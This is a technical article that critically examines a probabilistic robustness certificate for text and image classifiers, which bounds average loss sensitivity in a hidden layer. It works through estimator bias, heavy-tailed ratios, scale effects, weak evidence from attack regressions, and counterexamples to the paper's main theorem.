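# Certifying a classifier's probability of robustness from a bootstrap bound on its average sensitivity

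## What the certificate claims and how its parts fit together

A robustness certificate is a computed guarantee that small changes to a classifier's input will not change its performance much. *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proposed a certificate that gives this guarantee as a probability. The procedure draws a sample of data, estimates the average difference in the classifier's performance between similar data points, and converts that average into an upper limit on how often the difference is large.

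A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers of interest are neural networks, which pass the input through a series of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. A loss function compares a prediction with the correct class (the label) and returns zero for a perfect prediction and a larger number for a worse one. The crudest, the 0-1 loss, is 0 when the classifier is right and 1 when it is wrong. Cross-entropy, a finer measure, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.6 gives a loss of 0.511.

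A perturbation is a change to the input, such as noise on the pixels, a slight rotation or a swapped word. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that in many trained networks, a perturbation too small to see on a display can change the predicted class. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. A classifier is robust at an input if every sufficiently small perturbation leaves its outcome unchanged, or changes it only within some tolerance.

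Testing a classifier against known attacks can't establish that it is robust, because a better attack may come later, and later attacks have broken many defences. A certificate is supposed to cover the perturbations nobody tried. It guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so if the classifier is confidently wrong at a certified input, it stays confidently wrong nearby.

### Robust to every perturbation, or to most of them

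Under the stricter, worst-case notion of robustness, a classifier f is robust at input x within distance r if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ no farther than r from x. A single exception refutes the claim, and the region to check is enormous. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, put the number of neighbours of one small greyscale image of a handwritten digit at over 10²⁰⁰. Exact verification is possible, but it is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, a common type, so nobody expects a method that stays fast as networks grow.

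*Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) defines a classifier f's probabilistic robustness at an input x as the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ is drawn at random from a stated distribution of perturbations around x. One minus this probability is the share of perturbations that change the prediction. The worst-case test allows no such perturbations, so a classifier can fail it even when this share is one in a billion.

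Which notion of robustness matters depends on where the perturbations come from. *PRoA* (Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend, 2022) considers a self-driving car's camera shaking on a bumpy road, and compares the acceptable failure rate to the occasional lost message on a wireless network. The road shakes the camera at random, but an attacker searches for the one angle that fools the classifier and can usually find it with little effort, even when chance would hardly ever produce it. A low failure probability is therefore good evidence that the classifier will handle accidental perturbations, but poor evidence that it will withstand an attack.

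The weaker notion is also easier to achieve. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) identifies classes of problems in which a classifier can become probabilistically robust with almost no loss of accuracy and no more training data than ordinary learning requires, whereas worst-case robustness can require arbitrarily much data.

### Two probabilities that must stay apart

One can rarely compute a classifier's failure probability exactly, so one tests the classifier on a random sample, which may be unrepresentative. The resulting statement therefore contains two probabilities, as in "with 95% confidence, at most 2% of random perturbations change the outcome." The 2% is an upper limit on p, the rate at which the classifier fails in use. The 95% is the confidence level, 1 − α, where α is the chance of drawing a sample that gives a false limit.

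The certificate states with 95% confidence that at most 2% of perturbations succeed. Multiplying 0.95 by 0.98 and calling the classifier "93.1% robust" hides the difference between confidence and failure rate, since a certificate with 98% confidence that at most 5% of perturbations succeed gives the same product. Suppose a hundred teams each certify their own classifier this way, on separate samples. On average, no more than five of the hundred statements are false. Where the statement is true, users see at most two failures per hundred perturbations in the long run. Where it is false, the certificate doesn't limit the failure rate. Such a classifier might fail 30% of the time, and this would affect every user, because the sample isn't redrawn for each use. More data can allow a smaller α or a tighter limit, but reducing the true failure rate requires a better classifier.

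A certificate can have one of these probabilities without the other. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a classifier that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of its input. Their claim covers every perturbation within a radius, so it has no p. It still has an α because they estimate the vote from a sample. They set α at 0.001 in most experiments.

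Researchers have found this hard to state clearly. Mu and Lim complain that practical guarantees end up as the probability of a probability of a probability, and that each new parameter makes evaluation more confusing. Their complaint is fair as far as the wording goes. *Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (2021) defines η as the error rate and ε as the significance level, then swaps the two in its discussion. But leaving α out of the statement would not remove the sampling randomness it accounts for.

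Sampling error can legitimately be folded into a single rate, but doing so weakens the guarantee. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) bound how often their method approves an input whose prediction a perturbation has flipped. This rate is averaged over both future inputs and the samples used to calibrate the method. As they acknowledge, the rate can be higher than the stated level for the one calibration sample a user has. Sun and colleagues keep the two probabilities separate. With probability 1 − α, the number their algorithm returns is meant to be a valid bound on a failure probability.

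### Why the distance moved inside the network

Sun and colleagues wanted a certificate that works for text as well as images. The established method for images uses Lipschitz continuity, which means that a function's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the distance its input moves. Knowing that multiple, one can calculate how far an input can move before the predicted class could change. But this method needs a distance between inputs, and text has no natural one.

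Their example is the pair "I am happy" and "I am sad". Changing one to the other does not change the correct label if the task is to identify sentence structure, but it does if the task is to judge sentiment. A distance that places the two sentences close together suits the first task and misleads in the second, so no single distance on sentences works for every task. A further obstacle is that the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is not Lipschitz continuous in its standard form.

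Their answer has two parts. They measure distance in a hidden layer, between the lists of numbers the classifier computes from the two inputs; this is the representation distance, d. And they track the loss instead of the output. The loss change, ΔL, is the absolute difference between the losses at two labelled data points, each scored against its own label. A sentiment classifier that labels both sentences correctly has a 0-1 loss of 0 at each, so the loss change is 0, even though its output flipped, as it should have. With cross-entropy, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 for the respective correct labels give a loss change of about 0.41. (A classifier that is wrong about both sentences also has a 0-1 loss change of 0, which is the old gap between stability and correctness again.)

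A classifier's sensitivity, ε, is the average, over random pairs of data points, of the change in loss divided by the distance between their representations. In the paper, knowledge continuity means that ε stays below a stated value.

The procedure draws two data points independently, without perturbing either, and treats them as perturbations of each other if the distance between their representations is below a chosen radius, δ. Such a near pair counts as a robustness failure if the loss changes by more than a chosen tolerance, η, between the two points. Zhao's guide describes a related idea, probabilistic Lipschitzness, which also concerns random pairs of nearby inputs but measures distance between the inputs themselves.

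Sun and colleagues certify a probability rather than the worst case because much of a language model's representation space is what they call "dead space", points that no sentence produces. A worst-case claim would have to cover those points, while drawing from the data gives them no weight. However, a radius in a hidden layer does not translate into a list of permitted edits to a sentence. They concede that without a map from representations back to inputs, the certificate may not be directly informative for text. They suggest a more modest use than the word "certificate" implies, which is to check whether an attempt to make a model more robust has worked before releasing it.

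### An average, a bound on it, and Markov's inequality

The sensitivity is an average over all the pairs that the data distribution could produce, and no one can list them all. A Monte Carlo estimate uses the average over a random sample instead. The estimate converges to the true value as the sample grows. If the draws are independent, its typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the error.

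The estimate alone is unsafe because it can fall below the true value. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021) face this problem with a similar certificate in *CC-Cert*, where replacing the true average in the formula with a sample average may make the "upper bound" on failure too low. A one-sided upper confidence bound, U, corrects this. It is computed from the sample by a rule that gives at least the true value in at least a fraction 1 − α of all possible samples. No lower bound is needed, because overestimating the sensitivity only makes the certificate more cautious.

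For example, suppose 300 independent trials produce no failures. The estimated failure rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate were p, the probability of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 1%. So 1% is an upper bound with 95% confidence. Cohen and colleagues use the same formula, converted to a lower bound, when every noisy copy gets the same vote. The 95% means that the rule gives a true bound for at least 95% of repeated samples, although the bound from any one sample is either true or false.

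What remains is to get from an average to a probability, and Markov's inequality does this. For a quantity Z that is never negative and has a finite average E[Z], and for any threshold t > 0,

P(Z ≥ t) ≤ E[Z] / t.

The proof takes two lines. Write 1{Z ≥ t} for the quantity that is 1 when Z reaches t and 0 otherwise.

The inequality Z ≥ t · 1{Z ≥ t} always holds, because the right side is t when Z ≥ t and 0 otherwise.

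Averaging both sides gives E[Z] ≥ t · P(Z ≥ t); divide by t.

If the average loss change over a set of pairs is 0.02, then at most 0.02 / 0.5 = 4% of those pairs have a loss change of 0.5 or more. This limit can't be lowered without further information, because the average would be exactly 0.02 if the loss changed by 0.5 on 4% of pairs and not at all on the rest. If an unlucky sample put the average at 0.01, the same division would wrongly certify 2%, so the confidence bound on the average has to be computed before dividing.

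### The recipe, and where each step can fail

1. Sample labelled data points from the distribution the certificate is meant to cover. The danger is a sample from somewhere else. Data the classifier trained on will not do, since a classifier may behave better there than on new inputs. Nor does the guarantee follow the classifier to a new population: Sun and colleagues state that it gives no protection against attacks that use inputs from outside the data distribution.

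2. Estimate the sensitivity by averaging loss change over representation distance across pairs from the sample. The division is the weak spot, because a pair that almost coincides in the hidden layer can have a huge ratio. Take an invented case in which one pair in a thousand has a ratio of 50 and all the others have 0. The true average is 0.05. A sample of 500 independent pairs misses every large ratio about 61% of the time, and the estimate is then exactly zero.

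3. Bound the sensitivity from above. Sun and colleagues use the bootstrap, which gauges the sampling error by redrawing from the sample itself. The stated confidence level is then only as good as that approximation. In the invented case, redrawing from 500 zeros produces more zeros, and the upper bound is zero as well.

4. Convert the bound into a probability. A near pair that fails has a loss change above η and a distance below δ, so its ratio exceeds η/δ, and Markov's inequality limits how often that can happen. The result is the failure bound, and one minus it is the certified probability of robustness. Because the inequality uses nothing except the average, the failure bound can be far above the real failure rate, and if it reaches 1 it certifies nothing. There is a subtler trap in what the inequality counts. It limits the share of all pairs that are both near and failing, whereas a user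 wants to know what share of the near pairs fail. If near pairs are rare, the second share can be many times larger than the first.

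## Measuring sensitivity from sampled pairs of data points

The recipe's second step divides loss change by representation distance, so one has to settle where in the network to measure the distance, and how. Sun and colleagues write the classifier f as a chain of functions,

f = hₙ ∘ … ∘ h₁ ∘ h₀.

The function h₀ takes the input, h₁ takes whatever h₀ returned, and so on until hₙ returns the prediction. Each intermediate result belongs to a space with its own distance, and the paper's name for the whole arrangement is a metric decomposition. If fᵏ(x) stands for the numbers that layer k computes from the input x, the representation distance at that layer is

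d = dₖ(fᵏ(x), fᵏ(x′)).

One network has many such decompositions. The distance might be Euclidean distance, or cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their magnitudes. With images, the pixels themselves can serve as the layer, so the distance is again between inputs.

Transformers need an extra step because they compute a separate list of numbers for each token (a word or part of one), and film reviews differ in length. Sun and colleagues either keep only the last token's list or average the lists of all the tokens. Both methods discard information, so two different reviews can end up at distance zero. A metric allows that only for identical points, so they treat all points at distance zero from each other as one point. This satisfies the definition, but the rest of the network still computes from the full lists and may classify the two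 reviews differently.

### A calculation with four reviews

Fix one labelled point (x, y) and draw a second one, (x′, y′), at random from the data. The average ratio over the second draw is the k-volatility of the fixed point:

σₖ(x, y) = E[ΔL / d].

A classifier is pointwise knowledge continuous at (x, y) if its k-volatility there is below a stated value. It is knowledge continuous in expectation if its average k-volatility over all points is below that value. This average is the sensitivity, ε.

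Suppose a sentiment classifier has a layer that maps each review to a single number, and that it maps four reviews, A, B, C and D, to 0, 1, 3 and 5. A is favourable and the other three are unfavourable. The classifier labels only B incorrectly, as favourable, so the 0-1 losses are 0, 1, 0 and 0.

| Pair | Loss change | Distance | Ratio | Predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | same |
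| A and C | 0 | 3 | 0 | different |
| A and D | 0 | 5 | 0 | different |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | different |
| B and D | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | different |
| C and D | 0 | 2 | 0 | same |

The ratios add up to 1.75, and dividing by six pairs gives an estimated sensitivity of 0.29. Averaging each review's ratios with the other three gives its k-volatility, which is 0.58 for B, 0.33 for A, 0.17 for C and 0.08 for D. The mean of these four values is again 0.29. B's k-volatility is the highest because B is the one mistake, and D's is the lowest largely because D is far from B. Distance alone can keep a point's k-volatility low, even if the classifier would do badly on new points near it.

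The original definition of k-volatility averages only over points whose prediction differs from that of the fixed point. The later equations drop this condition. Applying it to the example removes the pairs A–B and C–D, and the average of the other four ratios is 0.19.

The condition removes the pair A–B, which had the highest ratio in the table, and it would remove similar pairs in other datasets too. With two classes and the 0-1 loss, two points with the same prediction can differ in loss only if their labels differ. The classifier has then failed to separate two inputs that belong to different classes, and the condition excludes every such failure from the measurement.

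Requiring the two inputs to have different predictions prevents division by zero, because the later layers must give the same prediction to inputs with exactly the same representation. This holds only if the representation is complete, which a token average is not. If f returns class probabilities instead of a class, the condition excludes almost no pairs, because two inputs rarely have exactly equal outputs. But the proof of the robustness theorem starts, as it must, from the average over all pairs, because an average can't limit failures that it leaves out. The paper's estimator also uses all pairs.

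### The estimator, line by line

Sun and colleagues call their estimator EstKVol. It runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of N labelled points and pick M of them at random.
2. Set a running total to zero.
3. Compute the classifier's loss at each of the M points.
4. For every i from 1 to M and every j from 1 to M, measure the distance between the representations of points i and j, divide the absolute difference of their losses by it, and add the result to the total.
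5. Return the total.

The last line of EstKVol returns a sum instead of the expected average. The missing division by M² does appear in the training procedure that uses the sensitivity as a penalty, and in a proof that the estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated samples. As printed, EstKVol's output at M = 32 is about a thousand times too large. A certificate computed from that output would not overstate the classifier's robustness, but its bound would be too loose to be useful.

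A less obvious problem is that line 4 pairs each point with itself, since i and j both run over the whole sample, and the ratio is then 0/0. Standard computer arithmetic returns "not a number" for 0/0, and adding that to the total makes the total "not a number" too, so working code has to depart from the printed algorithm. *Knowledge Continuity Regularized Network*, a model card (a short description of a trained model) on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists a "numerical stability denominator constant" of 0.01. A second card with the same title, for a model trained on the ANLI dataset, sets the constant to 1.0. Neither card specifies whether the code adds the constant to the distance or substitutes it when the distance is smaller, but either method turns the 0/0 terms into 0.

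Setting them to zero makes the estimate too low. Of the M² terms, M are self-pairs that contribute nothing, and each of the other M(M − 1) has an expected value of ε. Dividing the total by M² therefore gives, on average,

M(M − 1)ε / M² = ((M − 1) / M) ε.

At M = 32, one of the two batch sizes that Sun and colleagues mention, the estimate is about 3% low. At a batch size of 8, which the first model card lists, it would be 12.5% low. For the four reviews, the sixteen terms add up to 3.5, and dividing by 16 gives 0.22 instead of 0.29. The proof of unbiasedness does not account for this bias because it assigns the expected value ε to all M² terms, including self-pairs. A 3% error is small, but it is in the unsafe direction.

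The cure is to leave the self-pairs out of both the sum and the count:

ε̂ = (1 / (M(M − 1))) · Σ ΔLᵢⱼ / dᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≠ j.

This estimate is right on average, because any two distinct points in the sample are independent draws from the data. But pairs that share a point are not independent of each other. Thirty-two points make 496 pairs, and one badly misclassified review appears in 31 of them. If the ratio has a finite variance, which is not guaranteed, the variance of ε̂ for a large sample is about 4 · Var(σₖ) / M, where Var(σₖ) is the variance of k-volatility across data points. The precision therefore depends on the number of points, and the much larger number of pairs can make the estimate look more precise than it is.

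A simpler method avoids the overlap by shuffling the sample, then pairing the first point with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. No point appears twice, so 2m points give m independent ratios, and the textbook results on averages apply directly. However, the resulting estimate is at best as precise as the average over all pairs. The four reviews can be paired off in three ways, which give estimates of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their mean is 0.29, the same as the average over all six pairs, but any one of them could be well off. A sample of 15,000 reviews yields 7,500 disjoint pairs, compared with about 112 million pairs in total. Still, independent ratios make it far easier to justify a confidence bound, and with thousands of points that usually matters more than the lost precision.

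### Pairs that almost coincide

Neither average helps if the true sensitivity is infinite, and it can be.

Two points can differ in loss by a fixed amount however close together they are, for example when labels are inconsistent. If two people wrote nearly the same lukewarm review and one gave a good rating and the other a bad one, the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. The ratio of the loss difference to the distance d then grows as 1/d, so how large the ratios get depends on how often two random points are very close.

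If the representations spread smoothly over a surface of m dimensions, the probability that two of them lie within a small distance r of each other is roughly proportional to rᵐ, just as the area of a disc grows with r² and the volume of a ball with r³. For large t, this gives

P(1/d > t) = P(d < 1/t) ≈ C / tᵐ,

where C is a constant. The mean of 1/d and the mean of its square are integrals of this probability:

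E[1/d] = ∫ P(1/d > t) dt, which is finite only if m > 1.

E[1/d²] = ∫ 2t · P(1/d > t) dt, which is finite only if m > 2.

The variance is finite only if the mean square is finite. Here m is the intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the representations vary, which can be much smaller than the number of coordinates in the layer. For example, a layer may output hundreds of numbers per review while the representations of all the reviews lie close to a single curve running from hostile to favourable.

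Suppose, for example, that the representations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on a line, so that m = 1, and that half of all pairs differ in 0-1 loss regardless of distance. The mean is then infinite, and each tenfold increase in the number of sampled pairs adds about 2.3 to the typical estimate, without limit. A single estimate from a thousand pairs would still look ordinary, so it would not reveal the problem.

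When the intrinsic dimension m is between 1 and 2, the sensitivity is finite, but the estimate converges to it slowly. At m = 1.5, quadrupling the sample cuts the typical error by about 37% instead of the usual 50%. The usual confidence interval formulas also fail here because they assume a finite variance.

Cosine distance makes matters worse. For two lists scaled to length 1, it equals half the squared Euclidean distance, so a pair that is close by the Euclidean measure is much closer by the cosine one. Both thresholds double: the mean needs an intrinsic dimension above 4/2 = 2, and the variance one above 4. (Squaring also means that cosine distance is not strictly a metric, although Sun and colleagues list it as one. Directions at 0°, 45° and 90° are 0.29 apart at each step and 1 apart from end to end, so the detour is shorter than the direct route.)

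The conditions on m are weaker if nearby points differ in loss only where a smooth boundary runs between them, such as the one between two predicted classes. A very close pair is unlikely to straddle the boundary, which has the same effect as adding one dimension. Under Euclidean distance, the mean is then finite for any m above 0 and the variance for any m above 1. Relying on this requires knowing that the labels are clean.

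None of these conditions keeps the sensitivity finite if the data contain exact duplicates with different labels. If the same text appears once as favourable and once as hostile, the classifier makes the same prediction for both and is wrong about exactly one. The loss changes by 1 over a distance of 0, so the ratio is infinite. If two random draws have any chance of producing such a pair, the true sensitivity is also infinite, whatever the dimension.

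Sun and colleagues touch on this problem in a theoretical result that assumes the mean of 1/d is finite. They describe the assumption as generally reasonable for discrete data such as text, because sentences lie sparsely in the representation space. Strictly, the assumption is false for such data, because if there are only countably many possible texts, two independent draws can be the same text with positive probability, which gives d = 0. The assumption makes sense only if one excludes identical pairs, and even then it controls the ratio only when duplicates have the same label.

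A distance floor, τ, solves all of this at once. It is a positive number, no larger than the radius δ, that replaces any smaller distance, so the ratio becomes

ΔL / max(d, τ).

With the 0-1 loss and distances floored at τ, the ratio can't exceed 1/τ, so its mean and variance are finite in any dimension, even with duplicates. The certificate remains valid because the floored distance of a near pair is still at most δ. In the four-review example, a floor of 2 lowers the ratio for A and B from 1 to 0.5 and doesn't change the others, so the sensitivity falls from 0.29 to 0.21.

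Raising the floor τ lowers both the average ratio and the largest possible ratio, and each reduction tightens the certificate. The best choice for a single radius δ is therefore τ = δ, the highest value allowed. A lower floor is useful only when the same estimate is used for several radii, and the floor must then be no larger than the smallest radius.

The model cards could be read as adding a constant c to every distance, which also keeps the ratio bounded. The padded distance between a near pair can then be almost δ + c. This is harmless in a training penalty, but a certificate's failure bound must use δ + c in place of δ. With c = 1.0 and a radius δ of 0.5, using δ alone would make the bound three times too small.

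### What counts as near

Neither ε nor δ means much on its own, because both depend on the scale of the distances at a layer. If every distance at a layer is multiplied by 10, every ratio falls to a tenth of its value, and the radius that includes the same pairs becomes ten times larger. The product ε × δ, which enters the failure bound, stays the same, provided any floor is rescaled along with the distances.

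In a network of ReLU units, one can multiply the weights and offsets of one layer by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing any prediction. This rescaling reduces the sensitivity at the first of these layers by 90%, so at a fixed radius the certificate looks ten times better even though the classifier behaves as before. Training with the sensitivity as a penalty encourages such rescaling, because it is an easy way to make the penalty smaller.

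*When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (2026) documents the same weakness in another robustness proxy, which is based on the curvature of the loss. On trained image models, a shift that multiplied the raw proxy by 100 changed the models' probabilities and losses by at most 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴. A measure that can change a hundredfold with almost no effect on the outputs is a poor basis for ranking models.

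A simple partial remedy is to divide all distances by the typical distance between random pairs at that layer, measured on data kept apart from the certification sample. A radius of 0.1 then means a tenth of the typical distance in any network. This removes differences in overall scale but not the more basic dependence on the choice of layer. In the earliest layers, distance mostly reflects wording, so two reviews that share nearly every word but reach opposite verdicts can be close together. In a later layer that encodes the verdict, they are far apart. Because the two layers have different near pairs, a certificate for one does not apply to the other. Sun and colleagues found some evidence that the choice of layer matters when they trained with the penalty. Concentrating it on early layers gave less protection against attack, though the difference was large in only one of three models.

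A badly chosen distance can make the certificate meaningless. If any two different inputs are at distance 1, the sensitivity is just the average loss change, which is small for any accurate classifier, and a radius below 1 contains no pairs of different inputs. Sun and colleagues use this distance in one of their main theoretical results, that a classifier can be required to have knowledge continuity without losing accuracy. They admit that such distances trivialise robustness. A further result excludes them, but it covers only continuous functions and needs the assumption about 1/d. They suspect that the general claim fails when the distances must be reasonable, but leave the question open.

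Another of their results would make the choice of layer less worrying, but its proof has a gap. The claim is that a Lipschitz classifier with a Lipschitz loss and Lipschitz layers is automatically knowledge continuous, with a bound that depends on the layers' Lipschitz constants. A Lipschitz constant limits how far a layer can pull points apart, but the ratio becomes large when a layer pushes points together and makes their representation distance small. For example, a layer that shrinks one region of inputs to a tenth of its size and leaves the rest alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Every ratio within that region becomes ten times larger, but the stated bound doesn't change. The proof would need a limit on how much each layer can shrink distances, which ordinary networks don't guarantee.

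### Does the sensitivity track real attacks?

The definition of sensitivity doesn't guarantee that models with a high sensitivity are easier to attack. Sensitivity compares pairs of ordinary reviews, while an attacker edits one review until the prediction flips. Whether they are is an empirical question, and the main evidence comes from Sun and colleagues themselves, who presented the work as a poster at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference.

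They took seven language models: BERT, RoBERTa and T5 in two sizes each, and GPT-2. They fine-tuned each one (trained it further for a particular task) to judge whether a film review from the IMDB collection is favourable. Then they estimated the k-volatility at every layer and averaged over layers to get one number per model. To measure how easily each model could be fooled, they ran TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms until the prediction changes, on 15,000 test reviews and recorded how often it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

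Sun and colleagues then predicted attack success from the volatility score using ridge regression, which fits a straight-line relationship while discouraging large coefficients. The R², the share of the variation between models that the regression accounts for, was 0.35. It was 0.28 using only the model's type and size, and 0.48 using all the predictors together. They call the relationship with volatility alone a strong correlation and recommend the score as a substitute for running attacks that takes less computation.

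Seven data points are too few to support that. An R² of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.59. If we treat this as an ordinary regression, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least that strong in about one out of every six samples of seven points, and a 95% confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.93. The seven models also aren't independent cases, since four of them are BERT or its close relative RoBERTa.

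The R² of 0.48 is even weaker evidence. Type, size and volatility amount to four freely varying predictors, and an ordinary regression with four noise predictors and seven data points has an average R² of 4/6, or 0.67. The ridge penalty lowers the R² that noise would produce, so the comparison isn't exact, but 0.48 doesn't indicate that the predictors work.

Sun and colleagues also shuffled each predictor among the models and measured how far R² fell. Shuffling the volatility scores lowered R² the most, by 2.57, compared with 0.71 for the next predictor. (R² can fall by more than 1 because it is negative when the predictions are worse than guessing the average.) This shows that the fitted equation relies heavily on volatility, but it isn't evidence that the equation would work for an eighth model.

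The scale problem also affects comparisons between the seven models. Their layers have different widths, and all else being equal, Euclidean distances grow with the number of coordinates, which lowers the ratio. Sun and colleagues report a strong negative correlation between average volatility and model size. This may be partly because larger models are steadier and partly because their layers are wider, and raw scores aren't enough to separate the two effects.

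They also divided the networks' depth into nine bands and ran a separate regression for each to see which layers best predict attacks. The late layers did best, even though volatility there is low in almost all the models. This is plausible if the classification forms in the late layers, but the best of nine regressions on the same seven models will tend to look good by chance.

An attack's success rate also depends on the data used to fine-tune the model. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) reports TextFooler success rates of 67%, 55% and 49% after fine-tuning on three different datasets. Fine-tuning on another dataset beforehand raised the 55% rate to 60%. A ranking of seven models, each fine-tuned for one task, might well be different for another task.

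No one seems to have repeated the regression with more models, but some later work is consistent with the idea behind it. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) proves that distances between a network's outputs, or between its internal activations, limit how much its loss can differ from one kind of attack to another. In its experiments, the loss gap and the distance between outputs visibly rise and fall together over 25 rounds of fine-tuning. Neither the proof nor the experiments test the average ratio between random pairs of data points.

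*SALMAN* (2025), which is closer in purpose, ranks individual inputs by a different measure of local robustness for language models. It reports that the ranking separates robust inputs from fragile ones and helps direct attacks. Ranking inputs within one model avoids the problem of scale, because every input passes through the same layers. The same test would suit k-volatility, which is defined for each review separately. Sun and colleagues had already attacked 15,000 reviews per model, so they could have checked whether TextFooler was more likely to flip reviews with high k-volatility, using thousands of observations instead of seven.

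## From average sensitivity to a probability of failure

A sensitivity score that predicts attacks poorly could still support a certificate, because a certificate depends on a proof rather than a correlation. The proof must use an average ratio to limit how often the loss changes by more than the tolerance, η, between points closer than the radius, δ. Sun and colleagues offer Theorem 4.1 for this purpose, but it is false as stated, and invented datasets with two or three clusters provide counterexamples. A simpler statement about pairs of data points is true, takes a few lines to prove, and is enough to support the certificate.

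### What Theorem 4.1 claims

The theorem is about the neighbourhood of a reference set, A. This can be any set of labelled data points that a random draw has some chance of hitting, such as all the reviews of horror films in a collection of film reviews. P[A] is that chance. The other ingredients are:

- The distance from a point x to A, written dₖ(fᵏ(x), fᵏ(A)). This is the distance in layer k from the representation of x to the closest representation of any point in A.
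- The failure set, A′. It contains every labelled point whose loss differs from the losses in A by more than η on average.
- B, a number larger than any distance in the layer.
- ε, a value that the classifier's sensitivity stays below.

The claim is that

P[(x, y) is in A′ | dₖ(fᵏ(x), fᵏ(A)) < δ] ≤ εδ / (η · g),

where g = 1 − exp(−2(δ/B − s)²) and s = √(½ ln(2 / P[A])).

The vertical bar means "given that". If A is the horror reviews and the right side comes to 0.02, then among all reviews that lie within δ of some horror review, at most 2% differ from the horror reviews in loss by more than η on average. (The theorem as printed hides the constants in g behind a symbol for "of at least this order". The explicit version comes from the last line of the proof.)

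The factor εδ/η shrinks with a lower sensitivity, a smaller radius or a larger tolerance, as one would hope. The factor g is a lower limit on the share of the data near A.

Corollary 4.2 removes the need to know B. If distances in the layer have no upper limit, the bound becomes εδ / (η(1 − P[A])). If P[A] is also zero, the bound becomes εδ/η.

Sun and colleagues say that knowledge continuity can characterise the robustness of any subset of the data that has positive probability. If so, one could measure the sensitivity once, over all the data, and then certify any group, such as horror film reviews or very short reviews, by measuring only the group's size.

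### The two halves of the proof

The probability that a point near A is in A′ equals the share of points that are both near A and in A′, divided by the share that are near A. The proof bounds the first share from above and the second from below.

To bound the first share, Sun and colleagues start from the sensitivity, the average of ΔL/d over all pairs. No ratio is negative, so they can keep only the pairs with one point in A and the other near A, and what remains is still at most ε. Replacing each remaining distance by δ and multiplying through gives a total loss change of at most εδ. Markov's inequality with threshold η then shows that at most a share εδ/η of the points are both near A and in the failure set.

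For the second share they use McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far a function of several independent random inputs strays from its mean. If changing the i-th input alone can move the function's value, G, by at most cᵢ, then for every t > 0,

P(|G − E[G]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / (c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

In 100 coin flips, one flip can change the share of heads by at most 0.01, so the sum of squares is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01. By the inequality, the chance that the share differs from its mean by 0.2 or more is then at most 2 exp(−8), or about 0.07%. With a single flip, the sum of squares is 1 and the bound is 185%, which is useless because no probability exceeds 100%. The inequality is strong only when there are many inputs and each has a small influence.

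Sun and colleagues apply it to the distance from one random data point to A. There is only one input, and it can move the distance by as much as B, so they are in the position of someone with a single coin flip. If μ is the mean distance to A, their argument runs as follows:

1. Every point of A is at distance 0 from A, which is μ below the mean. Setting t = μ gives P[A] ≤ 2 exp(−2μ²/B²), and solving for μ gives μ ≤ sB.
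2. A point at distance δ or more is therefore at least δ − sB above the mean. Setting t = δ − sB gives P(distance ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2(δ/B − s)²).
3. Subtracting this from 1 gives a lower limit on the share of points nearer than δ.

### Two clusters and a contradiction

Suppose that 1% of reviews are sarcastic and that the classifier gets all of these and no others wrong, so the 0-1 loss is 1 for sarcastic reviews and 0 for the rest. Suppose also that, in some hidden layer, the sarcastic reviews form one tight cluster and the rest form another at a distance of 10. Let A be the sarcastic cluster, with δ = 1 and η = 0.5.

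The loss changes only between reviews from different clusters. These pairs make up 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of all pairs, and each has a ratio of 1/10, so the sensitivity is about 0.002. With B just above 10, g is 0.99. The theorem's bound is 0.00198 × 1 / (0.5 × 0.99), or about 0.004.

Which reviews belong to the failure set depends on which points its average covers, and the paper's verbal description, "an expected η change in loss", doesn't specify them. Suppose the average covers all the data. A sarcastic review has a loss of 1 while 99% of reviews have a loss of 0, so its average loss change is 0.99, well above the tolerance. Every sarcastic review is therefore in the failure set. Since only sarcastic reviews are within 1 of A, the true share of reviews in that range that belong to the failure set is 100%, but the theorem gives an upper bound of 0.4%.

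The formula in the NeurIPS version takes the average only over points in A, and on that reading the example does no damage, because the sarcastic reviews all have the same loss. A third cluster brings the contradiction back. Place three tight clusters at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 100:

| Cluster | Share of data | Loss | Part of A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 1 | yes |
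| Second | 45% | 0 | yes |
| Third | 10% | 0 | no |

Suppose δ is still 1 and η is 0.4. The sensitivity is 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 / 100, or about 0.005. With P[A] = 0.9 and B just above 100, g is 0.54 and the bound is about 0.023. But every point in the first two clusters differs in loss from half of A, so its average loss change over A is 0.5, which puts it in the failure set. These are the only points near A, so the true share is again 100%, against a limit of 2.3%. Averaging over all the data would give 0.55 for the first cluster and 0.45 for the second, both still above η, so the example refutes the theorem whichever average is used. It also refutes Corollary 4.2, since the three clusters could sit in an unbounded plane, where the corollary's limit is 12%.

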